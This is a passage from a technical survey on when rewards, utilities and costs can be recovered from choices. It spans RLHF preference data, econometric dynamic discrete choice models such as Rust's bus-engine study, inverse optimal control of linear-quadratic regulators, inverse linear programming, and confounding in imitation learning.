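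*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses signals such as response times to rank comparisons by the strength of the preference. Knowing that someone prefers A to B more strongly than C to D constrains the gaps in reward, and under suitable assumptions enough of these rankings determine the reward up to its scale and a constant. Response times also depend on reading speed and text difficulty, so the method ranks comparisons only within groups of similar comparisons, such as those made by one person. In simulations it matched ordinary Bradley-Terry training while using 61 to 83 percent as much data. The rankings still leave prompt offsets undetermined, because the strength of a preference between two answers to the same prompt depends only on the difference between their rewards.

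### Annotators who want different things

Most preference data pool the choices of many annotators. Suppose half of them rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair then splits 50–50. The same would happen if all six orders were equally common, and in both cases the Bradley-Terry model gives the three answers equal rewards. But in the first group B is everyone's second choice, which might make it the best answer to give, while in the second group a third of the annotators rank it last.

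Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, report a theorem that pairwise preferences cannot identify the distribution of annotator types, and that identifying it requires rankings of three or more answers. In the example, rankings would settle the question by showing whether B always comes second. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) credits Chidambaram and colleagues with a similar result about unobserved groups.

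A ranking of three options helps because it links several judgments by one person, and pairwise choices can do that too. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that, from anonymous labels, no method that minimizes an average loss can reliably estimate how much a difference in reward varies between people. Two labels from the same person are enough to overcome this limit. In the example, if there are only two types of people, everyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C. If all six orders are equally common, only a third of those who prefer A to B do.

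Strong assumptions can also make up for missing links. With three answers, a model with two types of annotator, each following its own Bradley-Terry model, has five unknowns but only three preference rates to determine them. With 50 answers, it has 99 unknowns and 1,225 rates. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) fitted such mixtures to repeated choices that language models made among 50 items. The mixtures often predicted new choices better than a single ordering did. In tests on simulated data, the method recovered up to four orderings well but did worse with five. With only two answers per prompt, as in much RLHF data, each prompt has just one preference rate, so separating the types requires assumptions that connect the prompts.

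An even split may reflect something other than lasting disagreement. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) considers the possibility that some people have no preference and a forced choice hides this. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) consider a person torn between two priorities, such as saving their mother and saving a thousand strangers. In their simulations, letting people say they could not decide considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences.

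Someone may want an automated system not to place a disproportionate share of harm on one group. The right decision in one case then depends on what the system does in all the others. Flanigan and Si also prove that case-by-case comparisons cannot reveal some priorities of this kind, even if the observer knows in advance that a person might hold them.

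## Recovering utilities from choices over time in econometrics

Economists have been inferring preferences from sequences of choices since the 1980s, largely separately from IRL. In their dynamic discrete choice models, a person repeatedly picks one of a few options, and each choice affects what the person faces later. Economists usually use these models to predict how people would respond to a policy that nobody has tried. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars so heavily that past data could not show what a lower tax would do. Researchers estimated car owners' preferences from their behavior under the high tax, and then simulated other tax rates.

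### Harold Zurcher's bus engines

The standard example comes from *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987). Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, decided every month whether to keep or replace each bus's engine. The state is the engine's mileage, which Rust divided into 90 bands of 5,000 miles. Upkeep costs more as the mileage grows, while a replacement costs a lump sum and resets the mileage to zero.

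If mileage were all that mattered, an optimal manager would replace every engine at the same mileage, but Zurcher did not. Rust therefore assumed that Zurcher also saw things missing from the records, perhaps an odd noise or a free bay in the workshop. In the model, each option's utility is r(s,a) + ε(a), where ε(a) is a random shock that Zurcher sees before choosing but the observer does not. The shocks are independent from month to month.

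With 90 bands and two options there are 180 utilities to find, but only 90 replacement probabilities to find them from. Rust got down to two unknowns by assuming that upkeep costs rise in proportion to mileage and that a replacement costs the same at any mileage. His algorithm guesses the two numbers, solves Bellman's equation, computes how likely Zurcher's actual choices would be, and then improves the guess. For one group of 37 buses, he compared a manager who cares about the future almost as much as the present with one who ignores it:

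| Monthly discount factor | Replacement cost | Rise in monthly upkeep per 5,000 miles | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9999 | 10.08 | 0.0023 | −3304.2 |
| 0 | 7.64 | 0.0715 | −3306.0 |

The costs are in units of the shocks' scale. A manager who ignored the future would replace an engine only to avoid this month's upkeep, so upkeep would have to rise about 30 times as fast to explain the same replacements. The two explanations fit almost equally well. Rust concluded that the data "clearly reject" the explanation that ignores the future, with a p-value of 0.053. Ferrall (2021), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, found errors in the original analysis and put the p-value at 0.078, although the abstract for the paper's later replication data describes the p-values as essentially unchanged. Either way, the evidence from these buses is borderline and depends on the assumption that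 upkeep costs rise linearly.

### The same probabilities from a different kind of randomness

Rust assumed that the shocks follow the Gumbel distribution, also called the type 1 extreme-value distribution. If the shocks have mean zero and scale λ, the best available option is worth on average

λ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/λ)

and the probability that action a is the best one is proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/λ). These are the formulas for the soft value and the policy of an MCE agent whose randomness bonus has weight λ. Kang proves that the two models agree exactly, so no record of states and actions can distinguish them.

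The bonus also has a counterpart, which is the average shock of the action a person chooses. When a person chooses action a, its shock is on average −λ log π(a|s), because people tend to take an option when its shock is favorable. In the two-state world with λ = 1, the agent stays at home on 33 percent of its visits, and the shock for staying averages 1.09 on those visits. Averaged over both actions, the chosen action's shock is 0.64, which is the entropy of the choice at home.

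An observer who only wants to predict behavior can use either model, but the difference matters to anyone who wants to help the agent. Suppose a helper makes the agent always move from home and always stay at work. If the agent's other choices were mistakes, its expected return from home rises from 6.0 to 9. If it had good reasons the helper couldn't see, its expected return falls from 10.9 to 9, because it can no longer act on them. Rawat and Rust side with the economists, since it is unclear why people would value randomness for its own sake. They also mention a third reading for one-off choices, in which the same probabilities arise because learning about the options takes effort.

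Econometricians assume a Gumbel distribution mainly for convenience. Christensen and Connault (2019), in *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness*, point out that economic theory rarely specifies the distribution and that the data often can't determine it. Predictions about new policies can be particularly sensitive to the choice, because they may depend on rare shocks that never affected the observed decisions. Their method finds the highest and lowest predictions over all distributions within a chosen distance of the assumed one.

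### From probabilities back to utilities

Rust's algorithm must solve the decision problem again for every guess at the utilities. In 1993, Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller found a shortcut that also shows exactly what information is missing. It has three steps and assumes that the dynamics, γ and λ are known (λ is set to 1 here).

The first step turns log-probabilities into differences in value between the actions in each state, as for a Boltzmann-rational agent. In the two-state world, moving from home is worth 0.69 more than staying there, and staying at work is worth 1.69 more than leaving.

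The second step needs one action in each state, the anchor, whose utility the researcher already knows. Write b for the anchor in state s. The formula for the policy gives V(s) = Q(s,b) − log π(b|s), and replacing Q(s,b) by its definition gives

V(s) = r(s,b) − log π(b|s) + γ Σ p(s′|s,b) V(s′)

Everything here is known except V, so there is one linear equation per state. If the researcher knows that moving has a utility of 0 in both states, the equations are

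- V(home) = 0.41 + 0.9 V(work)
- V(work) = 1.86 + 0.9 V(home)

with the solution V(home) = 10.94 and V(work) = 11.70.

The third step puts these values into the earlier formula for an MCE agent's reward. This gives the true rewards, 0 for staying at home and 1 for staying at work.

### Why the choice of zero matters

Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved in 2002 that observed choices cannot be used to test the anchor, the utilities assumed for one action in each state. If the distribution of shocks is known, then for any discount factor below 1 and any anchor, exactly one set of utilities for the remaining actions reproduces the observed choices perfectly. For a fixed discount factor, the resulting utilities differ by potential shaping, the same ambiguity that remains in IRL with noisy demonstrations.

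Many researchers set the anchor's utility to zero. In a one-off choice this is harmless, because adding the same number to every option's utility doesn't change which option is best. But in a dynamic model the researcher sets a separate zero in each state, and people's actions affect which state they will be in. Setting "stay" to zero in both states of the example means assuming that staying at work is as pleasant as staying at home.

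Under that wrong assumption, the three steps give a utility of 9 for moving from home and −10 for moving from work. This is the shaped reward from earlier, with a potential of 10 at work. It fits the agent's behavior perfectly, but its predictions are right for some changes and badly wrong for others. The table gives the predicted probabilities of moving from home and of staying at work.

| Change | "Move" set to 0 (correct) | "Stay" set to 0 (wrong) |
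|---|---|---|
| none | 0.67 and 0.84 | 0.67 and 0.84 |
| moving from home costs 1 more | 0.60 and 0.92 | 0.60 and 0.92 |
| the utility of staying at work doubles | 0.84 and 0.98 | 0.67 and 0.84 |
| moving from home succeeds half the time | 0.63 and 0.89 | 0.96 and 0.15 |
| the discount factor falls to 0.5 | 0.59 and 0.79 | 0.99 and 1.00 |

A known extra cost is safe because it adds the same amount to both sets of utilities, so they still differ only by shaping. Doubling is unsafe because a utility of zero stays zero when doubled. When moves start to fail, the wrong utilities still give 9 for every attempt to leave home, including failed ones, so the predicted agent leaves work to try again. In the last two rows, even the predicted direction of the change at home is wrong.

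Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan (2021), in *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization*, report the same pattern for firms that enter and leave a market. In 2014, Aguirregabiria and Junichi Suzuki showed that researchers cannot separately identify the entry cost, the fixed cost of operating and the scrap value (what a firm receives when it closes) from a firm's choices. Suppose γ = 0.9 and a firm that enters this year starts operating next year. Raising the scrap value by 100, raising the entry cost by 90 and lowering the yearly fixed cost by 10 leaves every decision the same. Most studies set one of the three to zero. Aguirregabiria and Suzuki found this harmless for predicting the effect of a subsidy or tax of known size, but if a policy changes the transition probabilities or the discount factor, the prediction can be biased and sometimes has the wrong sign. In 2021, Myrto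 Kalouptsidi, Paul Scott and Eduardo Souza-Rodrigues extended the analysis to nearly every kind of prediction that applied researchers make with models of a single decision maker.

Predictions about even a known subsidy can be unreliable when firms respond to one another. A subsidy that makes one firm more likely to enter changes what its rival can expect, much as a change in the rival's transition probabilities would. When firms are bought and sold, their prices can help because they are evidence of the value of being in the market, which choices alone do not reveal. Kalouptsidi used this approach for bulk shipping. Without such prices, researchers can still assume that all three amounts are positive and report a range.

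Comparing fixed policies under the original dynamics requires no anchor. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, show that log π can replace the unknown utilities in such comparisons. In the two-state world, log π gives a return of −10.9 for never leaving home and −1.9 for going to work and staying there. The difference is 9, the same as under the true reward, although neither return is correct by itself.

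### A test for harmless normalizations

Kang describes the anchor as a normalization and not a restriction, while Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". Gao (2026), in *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality*, offers a criterion that explains both views. A normalization picks one member of each equivalence class of the original model, so it is harmless for any quantity that is the same throughout each class. If a quantity varies within a class, any exact figure for it comes from the researcher's choice of member. Skalse and colleagues use essentially the same test to decide whether a use of a reward function tolerates ambiguity.

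By this criterion, Kang is right about fitting behavior in one environment, because every member of the class fits it equally well. But predictions for new transition probabilities differ across the class, so Rawat and Rust are right about those.

Percentages often fail the test, and Gao compares them to temperatures. Warming from 1°C to 11°C is an increase of 1,000 percent in Celsius, 53 percent in Fahrenheit and 3.6 percent in Kelvin, because the scales have different zero points. In the two-state world, replacing the procrastinator's policy with the optimal one raises the return from about 3.1 to 9, or about 190 percent. Adding 5 to every reward would not change the agent's behavior, but the same replacement would then raise the return from 53.1 to 59, or 11 percent.

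Gao also warns that a harmless normalization can become restrictive when a researcher adds further assumptions. Suppose the researcher sets both utilities for staying to zero and then assumes that moving costs the same in either direction. The second assumption is true in the two-state world, but combined with the first, it means the model cannot fit the data, which then require 9 in one direction and −10 in the other.

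### How much people care about the future

Magnac and Thesmar's result implies that behavior does not identify the discount factor either. If moving has a utility of 0, the behavior in the two-state world fits a discount factor of 0.9 with utilities of 0 for staying at home and 1 for staying at work. It fits a discount factor of 0 equally well, with utilities of −0.69 and 1.69. The agent might go to work because it is looking ahead, or because it dislikes staying at home.

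Many studies assume a value for the discount factor, such as 0.95. Others look for a variable that affects future payoffs but not current ones. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2019) discusses an example from Medicare's drug insurance. Patients paid 25 percent of their drug costs while their total for the year was between $275 and $2,510, and then the full cost up to $5,726. A patient close to $2,510 pays the same for the next prescription as one further below that limit, but is closer to losing the discount. If patients cut back before they reach the limit, they must be thinking ahead.

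In the two-state world, it would be enough to know that staying at home has the same utility as moving. Any preference for moving must then come from the future. With moving set to 0, subtracting the two equations for V gives V(work) − V(home) = 1.45/(1 + γ), so the observed preference of 0.69 requires

0.69 = γ × 1.45 / (1 + γ)

The only solution is γ = 0.9, apart from rounding. A researcher who had wrongly set the utility of staying to 0 would find that no discount factor works. Restrictions like this can reveal some mistaken assumptions, which the unrestricted model cannot do because it fits any pattern of choices.

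A single restriction on utilities does not always determine a single discount factor, although many applied studies have assumed that it does. Abbring and Daljord construct an example with three states and two options, in which people choose the first option 50, 49 and 10 percent of the time, respectively. Abbring and Daljord assume that the first option has the same utility in the first two states and, as is usual, set the second option's utility to zero. Discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95 then both fit the data exactly, because putting little weight on a large difference in future prospects can lead to the same choices as putting a lot of weight on a small one. In general, such a restriction leaves only a finite number of possible discount factors, if values very close to 1 can be ruled out.

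The answer is unique for problems like Zurcher's, provided the restriction picks up some difference in what happens later. Whatever he does this month, replacing the engine next month resets its mileage, so the effects of this month's choice don't continue indefinitely. This makes the equation for γ linear. But the result still requires the right distribution of shocks. Abbring and Daljord cite work by Andriy Norets and Xun Tang showing that if this distribution can be almost anything, every discount factor from 0 to 1 remains possible.

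### Estimators that join the two fields

Classical methods need the transition probabilities and a list of all the states, which is impractical when the state includes, say, a page of text. Rawat and Rust describe several recent methods that borrow from machine learning to avoid this. Karun Adusumilli and Dita Eckardt keep Hotz and Miller's approach but estimate the future terms by temporal-difference learning, a reinforcement learning technique that works directly from observed transitions. GLADIUS, by Kang and colleagues, trains one neural network to estimate Q and another to estimate the average value of the next state. Subtracting γ times the second estimate from the first gives the utility. Van der Laan and colleagues estimate the policy and the dynamics with flexible machine learning models and still obtain valid confidence intervals.

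These methods make estimation easier but still need an anchor or a similar assumption. GLADIUS uses an action whose utility is known in each state. Van der Laan and colleagues generalize this by assuming that the researcher knows the average utility of some reference policy in each state. Adversarial IRL trains a classifier to distinguish a demonstrator's steps from a learner's, and is designed to split the resulting score into a reward and a potential. Kang shows that, with deterministic transitions, even perfect training recovers only log π, which Hotz and Miller's first step already uses. Splitting log π correctly requires further assumptions, such as a reward that depends only on the state.

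A 2026 study by Lee and colleagues, which Rawat and Rust describe, gets around that restriction by anchoring the utility of quitting. The researchers applied adversarial IRL to readers of serialized fiction, using the chapters' text as part of the state. They assumed that a reader who quits gets zero utility and never returns, which fixes the potential. Their simulations suggested that a publisher would earn more by charging for the most engaging episodes and leaving weaker ones free. The anchor is plausible, but it requires quitting to have the same utility after every chapter, including one that ends on a cliffhanger.

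## Recovering costs from controllers and from solutions of optimization problems

Control engineers and operations researchers usually work with costs, which are negative rewards. In the classical versions of their problem, the agent always acts optimally, so an observer cannot use its mistakes to learn how much it prefers one action to another. The observer instead assumes a simple form for the cost, and much of what the observer appears to learn from the data depends on that assumption.

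### Kalman's question

Many controllers follow a linear feedback law, in which the correction is proportional to the deviation from a target. In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, Kalman (1964) asked which quadratic costs make a given linear law optimal.

In the simplest case, one number x measures the deviation and one number u is the control. The deviation changes according to dx/dt = ax + bu, and the controller minimizes

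∫ (q x² + r u²) dt

over unlimited time, without discounting. Here q is the weight on deviations and r the weight on effort. The lowest possible cost from x has the form px², where p solves the Riccati equation, the counterpart of Bellman's equation for this problem:

q + 2ap − b²p²/r = 0

The optimal law is u = −Kx with K = bp/r. An observer who knows a, b and K can work backward. Substituting p = rK/b into the Riccati equation gives

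q/r = K² − 2aK/b

With a = b = 1 and K = 3, the ratio is 9 − 6 = 3. The weights could be 3 and 1, or 300 and 100, since multiplying both by the same number does not change the law.

Here the control can take any value and K changes whenever q/r does, so the observer gets an equation rather than only the inequalities that an optimal agent revealed in the two-state world.

### Several costs behind one controller

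With more than one state variable, even the ratios between the weights can be ambiguous. Suppose a cart on a track has position x₁ and velocity x₂, and its motor sets the acceleration u, so that dx₁/dt = x₂ and dx₂/dt = u. The observed law is u = −x₁ − 2x₂. This law minimizes the total over time of

x₁² + 2w x₁x₂ + 2x₂² + u²

for every w between −1.41 and 1.41. (Outside that range, some combinations of position and velocity would have a negative cost.) With w = 1, the controller seems to object to moving away from the target, and with w = −1, to moving toward it. The behavior is the same because 2x₁x₂ is the rate of change of x₁². Its total over a run is the final x₁², which is zero once the cart has come to rest at the target, minus the initial x₁², which the controller cannot affect. The extra term is therefore potential shaping in continuous time.

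In the one-variable case, shaping did not prevent the observer from identifying the ratio q/r, because the rate of change of x² is 2ax² + 2bxu and the assumed form of the cost has no xu term. If the observer allowed such a term, q/r would no longer be identifiable.

With n state variables, the cost is generally xᵀQx + uᵀRu, where Q and R are symmetric matrices. Q contains n(n + 1)/2 separate numbers, while a law with m controls has only nm coefficients. For the cart, Q has three numbers and the law has two coefficients; with six state variables and one control, Q has 21 and the law has six. Zhang and Ringh (2023), in *Inverse optimal control for averaged cost per stage linear quadratic regulators*, construct discrete-time examples in which different Q give the same law. They conclude that, in such cases, an observer can at best find some Q that reproduces the true law.

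A noisy controller provides more numbers, but the reward is still ambiguous in the same way. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch consider an MCE agent with one state variable and one control, drawn from a normal distribution whose mean is a linear function of the state. The quadratic reward has six coefficients, but the policy supplies only three numbers (a slope, an offset and a variance). The remaining three degrees of freedom correspond to the coefficients of a quadratic value function. Assuming a quadratic reward reduces the ambiguity from an arbitrary function of the state to three numbers, one of which only adds a constant to the reward.

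### Controllers that no quadratic cost explains

Some reward always fits the observed policy in a finite MDP, but a linear control law may not fit any cost of the assumed form. With a = b = 1, any K above 1 brings the deviation back to zero, but K = 1.5 gives q/r = 2.25 − 3 = −0.75, which means the cost would have to reward deviations. Only laws with K of at least 2 fit a cost with nonnegative q.

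Kalman found a test that does not require working out the cost. Imagine cutting the feedback loop and feeding in a wave of frequency ω. The return difference is the gap between the wave that goes in and the wave that comes back, relative to the one that goes in. For a system with a single control, Kalman proved that a stable law is optimal for some quadratic cost if and only if the return difference has an absolute value of at least 1 at every frequency. In the one-variable case,

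|1 + Kb/(iω − a)|² = 1 + b²(q/r)/(ω² + a²)

so the test amounts to checking that q/r is not negative. At frequency zero, the left side is 4 for K = 3 and 0.25 for K = 1.5. Engineers already had a reason to want a large return difference, because it means that feedback reduces the effect of variations in a system's components. Brian Anderson later extended the condition to several controls, according to *Continuous-Time Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control Problem* (2018).

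A later formulation lets a computer search for the cost directly. For a system dx/dt = Ax + Bu with the law u = −Kx, the unknown matrices P, Q and R must satisfy

- BᵀP = RK
- Q = KᵀRK − AᵀP − PA

where xᵀPx and xᵀQx are never negative, and uᵀRu is positive for every nonzero u. The equations are linear in the unknowns, so this is a semidefinite program, a type of problem that computers can solve efficiently. *Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2018) traces the approach to a 1994 book by Stephen Boyd and colleagues. Priess, Conway and colleagues (2015), in *Solutions to the Inverse LQR Problem With Application to Biological Systems Analysis*, developed a version for unknown Q and R in order to study the goals of biological movement. If many costs fit, the program returns just one of them unless the user asks for more.

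If no cost fits an expert's behavior exactly, the method in *A Convex Optimization Approach to Model-Free Inverse Optimal Control with Provable Convergence* (2025) can find the closest linear-quadratic model. *Fitting a Linear Control Policy to Demonstrations with a Kalman Constraint* learns a policy instead, using the Kalman constraint to consider only control laws that are optimal for some cost.

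The observer can also allow costs that include a product of state and control. One such cost, (u + Kx)², is zero whenever the controller follows its law and positive otherwise, so it fits every linear law, including K = 1.5. It is another form of the pay-as-seen reward. Failing Kalman's test therefore rules out only costs without a product of state and control, and the controller may still be optimizing a cost that has one.

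### Deadlines and repeated planning

A controller with a deadline may also have a terminal cost, xᵀFx, on the state in which it finishes. Its optimal law changes as the deadline approaches, which gives the observer more information. Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Continuous-Time Linear Quadratic Regulator*, worked out what an observer can learn from the whole time-varying law:

- If Q and F are known, R is unique exactly when the rows of the law's matrix are linearly independent over the period. This can happen only if no control merely duplicates the effect of others.
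- If R is known and the system is controllable, meaning that the controls can steer it from any state to any other, then knowing either Q or F determines the other.

The cart shows why the observer must know either Q or F. Raising w by 0.5 adds half of the final x₁² to the total cost, apart from a term that depends only on the start. Lowering the terminal weight on x₁² by 0.5 cancels this addition, provided that the weight was large enough. The same difficulty arose for MCE agents with a deadline, where the observer had to know the reward for the final state.

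*Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse LQR with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) avoids this trade-off by assuming that the terminal cost is a fixed multiple of the state cost. If the scale of R is also fixed and two indices of how informative the trajectories are are both positive, noiseless trajectories can determine both the dynamics and the costs. In *Inverse Problems for Costs and Controls in LQG MFGs* (2026), the system is a large crowd in which each agent responds to the crowd's average state. With n state variables, the observer needs to see crowds with n starting averages, none of which is a weighted sum of the others. The observations then determine the agents' optimal control, and a semidefinite program finds costs that fit.

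Many real controllers plan a fixed number of steps ahead, carry out only the first step and then plan again. Jin, Li and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems*, showed that the number of unknown coefficients in the cost can be at most

- m times the number of observations, and
- m(n + 1), the number of coefficients in the controller's law, or mn if the law has no constant term.

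These conditions are necessary but not sufficient. A new observation also adds nothing if its state lies on the line through two earlier states, or more generally in the flat space that the earlier states span, because all costs that fit the data predict the same action at each point in that space.

If only the linear terms of the cost are unknown, one exact observation gives as much information as any amount of data. When the linear terms for both state and control are unknown, at least n numbers remain undetermined, but every cost that fits the data correctly predicts the controller's action in every state as long as the dynamics and the planning horizon stay the same.

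Jin and colleagues also tested whether an inferred cost could predict behavior after the planning horizon changed. They used a system like the cart, with three unknown numbers in Q and only two coefficients in the law, so by their own count the data could not determine Q. The controller planned ten steps ahead, and they observed eight of its actions. They then predicted its actions in 1,000 new states with shorter horizons:

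| Method | Mean error, four steps ahead | Mean error, two steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Infer a cost and plan again | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| Copy the observed law | 0.70 | 1.86 |

The inferred cost was wrong but still much more useful than a copy of the behavior. Adding 5 percent noise to the observed actions hardly changed its errors (0.14 and 0.35), which suggests that the errors came mainly from the ambiguity in Q and not from imprecise data.

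### The costs that explain one decision

Inverse optimization is the same problem for a single decision, such as a delivery route or a diet. The standard case is a linear program, which minimizes a weighted sum of the decision variables subject to linear constraints. The observer knows the constraints and the solution, and wants to find the weights, or costs.

Suppose the decision is a point in a square, with x₁ and x₂ each between 0 and 1, and the agent minimizes c₁x₁ + c₂x₂. If the agent chooses the corner (0, 0), neither cost can be negative, since otherwise the agent would have increased that variable. Any other pair of costs fits, so the possible costs fill a quarter of the plane. This is a cone, because any positive multiple of a cost that fits also fits. (The inequalities that Ng and Russell derived for an optimal agent define a cone too.) Other points leave different cones:

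| Observed decision | Costs that fit |
|---|---|
| corner (0, 0) | c₁ ≥ 0 and c₂ ≥ 0 |
| middle of the bottom edge (0.5, 0) | c₁ = 0 and c₂ ≥ 0 |
| center (0.5, 0.5) | only c₁ = c₂ = 0 |

The same rule applies to every linear program. The costs that fit are the nonnegative combinations of the coefficient vectors of the constraints that hold with equality at the solution. Costs of zero always fit because they make every decision optimal, as a constant reward does in an MDP.

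Ahuja and Orlin (2001), in *Inverse Optimization*, choose among the possible costs by starting from a prior guess and changing it as little as possible. They proved that this inverse problem is a linear program if the change is measured by the sum of the changes or by the largest one. In the square, suppose the guess is (−1, 2) and the agent chooses (0, 0). The smallest change gives (0, 2). These costs make every point on the bottom edge optimal, so they are consistent with the agent's choice but don't predict it. In general, if the guess does not already fit, the nearest costs lie on the boundary of the cone, where other decisions are also optimal.

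The ambiguity is sometimes an advantage. In one of Ahuja and Orlin's examples, a planner wants drivers to take the routes that minimize total travel time across a road network, and looks for tolls that would make those routes the drivers' own best choices. Many sets of tolls may work, and the planner can pick the cheapest. But in another example, geologists use the arrival times of earthquake waves to infer how fast the waves travel through different parts of the ground. These speeds have true values, and picking the solution closest to a prior guess does not establish that it is correct.

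Without a prior guess, the observer needs a normalization that excludes the all-zero cost vector. *Pooled Inverse Optimization* (Ahmadi, Ganjkhanloo and Ghobadi, 2026) compares two. One requires the squares of the costs to sum to 1, which fixes the scale but leaves infinitely many possible cost vectors at any corner. The other requires the costs to be nonnegative and sum to 1, which can leave a single answer, but only because it also rules out negative costs. In one of the paper's examples, the cone runs from the direction (1, 0) to (1, −1), so only (1, 0) satisfies the second normalization. The observer would then recover (1, 0) even if the true costs were (2, −1).

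### Several decisions

Seeing the same decision again does not shrink the cone. Ahmadi and colleagues show that this is normal when the constraints stay the same. If the possible decisions are bounded and the costs come from a continuous distribution, the best decision is a single corner with probability one, and the cone at a corner always has as many dimensions as there are costs.

Decisions under different constraints can shrink the cone of possible costs. If the agent that chose (0, 0) must now satisfy x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 and chooses (1, 0), the first variable must cost no more per unit than the second, so c₁ ≤ c₂. If the requirement then changes to x₁ + 2x₂ ≥ 1 and the agent chooses (0, 0.5), half a unit of the second variable must cost no more than one unit of the first, so c₂ ≤ 2c₁. Together, the two decisions narrow the cone from a quarter of the plane to a wedge in which c₂/c₁ lies between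 1 and 2. Further well-chosen constraints could narrow the range of this ratio as much as the observer likes, but the scale of the costs would remain unknown.

If part of the objective is known and varies, even the scale can be identifiable. *Inverse Portfolio Optimization with Synthetic Investor Data* (2025) considers investors who weigh expected returns against risk and against a cost attached to each asset. Suppose two unrelated assets are equally risky, each with a standard deviation of 20 percent, and the first has an expected return 2 percentage points higher. An investor puts 60 percent of their money in it. Either of these investors would do so:

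| Investor | Risk aversion | Extra cost of the second asset | Share in first asset | Share if the return gap rises to 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.5 | none | 60% | 65% |
| B | 5 | 2 points | 60% | 62.5% |

Observing how the two investors respond to the new returns would separate them, but observing the same portfolio again would not. The costs still need to be normalized, because adding the same amount to both costs would not change how the investor divides a fixed sum.

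### Noisy decisions

Noise is a particular problem for linear programs. If the true decision is the corner (0, 0) but the recorded one is (0.01, 0.02), only zero costs would make the recorded decision exactly optimal. Earlier methods therefore looked for the costs that made the recorded decisions as close to optimal as possible. Aswani, Shen and Siddiq (2015) proved in *Inverse Optimization with Noisy Data* that two of these methods converge to the wrong answer even with unlimited data.

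This happens because the methods measure errors by how much worse off they would leave the agent, although measurement noise has nothing to do with the agent's preferences. For example, a homeowner might set the air conditioning to its coldest level on every hot day, while a faulty sensor often records a setting one degree warmer. If the homeowner cares a lot about comfort, each of these records looks like a large mistake. The method can make the mistakes look smaller by inferring that the homeowner cares less about comfort.

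Aswani and colleagues instead minimize the squared distance between the recorded decisions and the decisions that the model predicts. The estimates converge to the true parameters under some regularity assumptions and three further conditions:

- Each recorded decision is an optimal one plus independent noise that averages zero.
- Any wrong parameter value predicts different decisions in some situations that actually occur.
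- Ties between optimal decisions have probability zero.

The second condition, identifiability, often fails when the constraints and objective never change, as *An Ensemble Learning Framework for Model Fitting and Evaluation* (2018) points out. In the square, costs of (1, 1) and (1, 2) both predict (0, 0) every time, so an observer can predict the decision perfectly but never learn the costs. The general problem is also NP-hard, as Aswani and colleagues proved, so no efficient algorithm is likely to solve every case. One of their two algorithms is practical only for up to four or five parameters.

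For repeated observations of a single decision, Ahmadi and colleagues fit one decision to all the records and report its whole cone. Suppose the records average (0.01, 0.02). The nearest point that is optimal for some nonzero costs is (0, 0.02), on the left edge of the square. Only costs proportional to (1, 0) make that point optimal, so a tiny measurement error would shrink the reported cone from a quarter of the plane to a single line and make the costs look almost fully identified. Their method therefore moves the estimate to a nearby corner if the corner fits the records nearly as well. As the number of records grows, the probability that it finds the true corner, and with it the true cone, approaches one.

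## When the demonstrator and the observer see different things

So far the observer has either seen everything the demonstrator acted on or assumed a distribution for the hidden part, as Rust did with Zurcher's shocks. An observer who does neither can still compute a reward from the formulas, but it may have little to do with what the demonstrator wants.

Suppose a demonstrator sees how a fair coin has landed, calls "heads" or "tails", and earns a reward of 1 if the call matches the coin. The observer hears the calls but never sees the coin. Half the calls are "heads", as they might be if the demonstrator didn't care about the outcome, so an observer who assumes a Boltzmann-rational or MCE agent will infer that the two calls have equal rewards. Raising the reward to 1,000 would not change the calls. An imitator who calls "heads" or "tails" at random with equal probability wins half the time,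 while the demonstrator always wins. The example is adapted from *Causal Imitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), where the demonstrator earns the reward for a mismatch.

### Confounding

In a causal diagram, an arrow runs from each variable to whatever it directly affects. The coin game has three arrows:

- coin → call
- call → payment
- coin → payment

The coin is a confounder, a hidden common cause of the action and the reward. Whenever the demonstrator calls "heads", the payment is 1, but someone who could not see the coin and had to call "heads" every time would average 0.5. Neither call is better for that person, so the inferred indifference would be correct. It is wrong for the demonstrator, who on every round has one call worth 1 more than the other.

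*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives a more realistic case. A developer wants to use drone footage of a highway to learn when a car should accelerate. The footage shows positions and speeds but not the tail light of the car in front, which the human driver also watches. In a simple numerical version, the driver always earns a reward of 1, while an imitator that perfectly copies how the driver's acceleration depends on the visible variables earns 0.5, and more footage would not improve this.

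### When imitation still works

Zhang and colleagues proved that the diagram alone guarantees successful imitation exactly when some set of variables the imitator can see passes a "backdoor" test. The test uses a copy of the diagram without the arrows that leave the action, so any remaining link between action and reward comes from common causes. A set passes if, once its values are known, the action gives no further information about the reward in this altered diagram. The imitator then copies how the demonstrator's actions depend on that set and ignores everything else. For instance, positions and speeds would pass if the tail light affected the reward only through the driver's acceleration.

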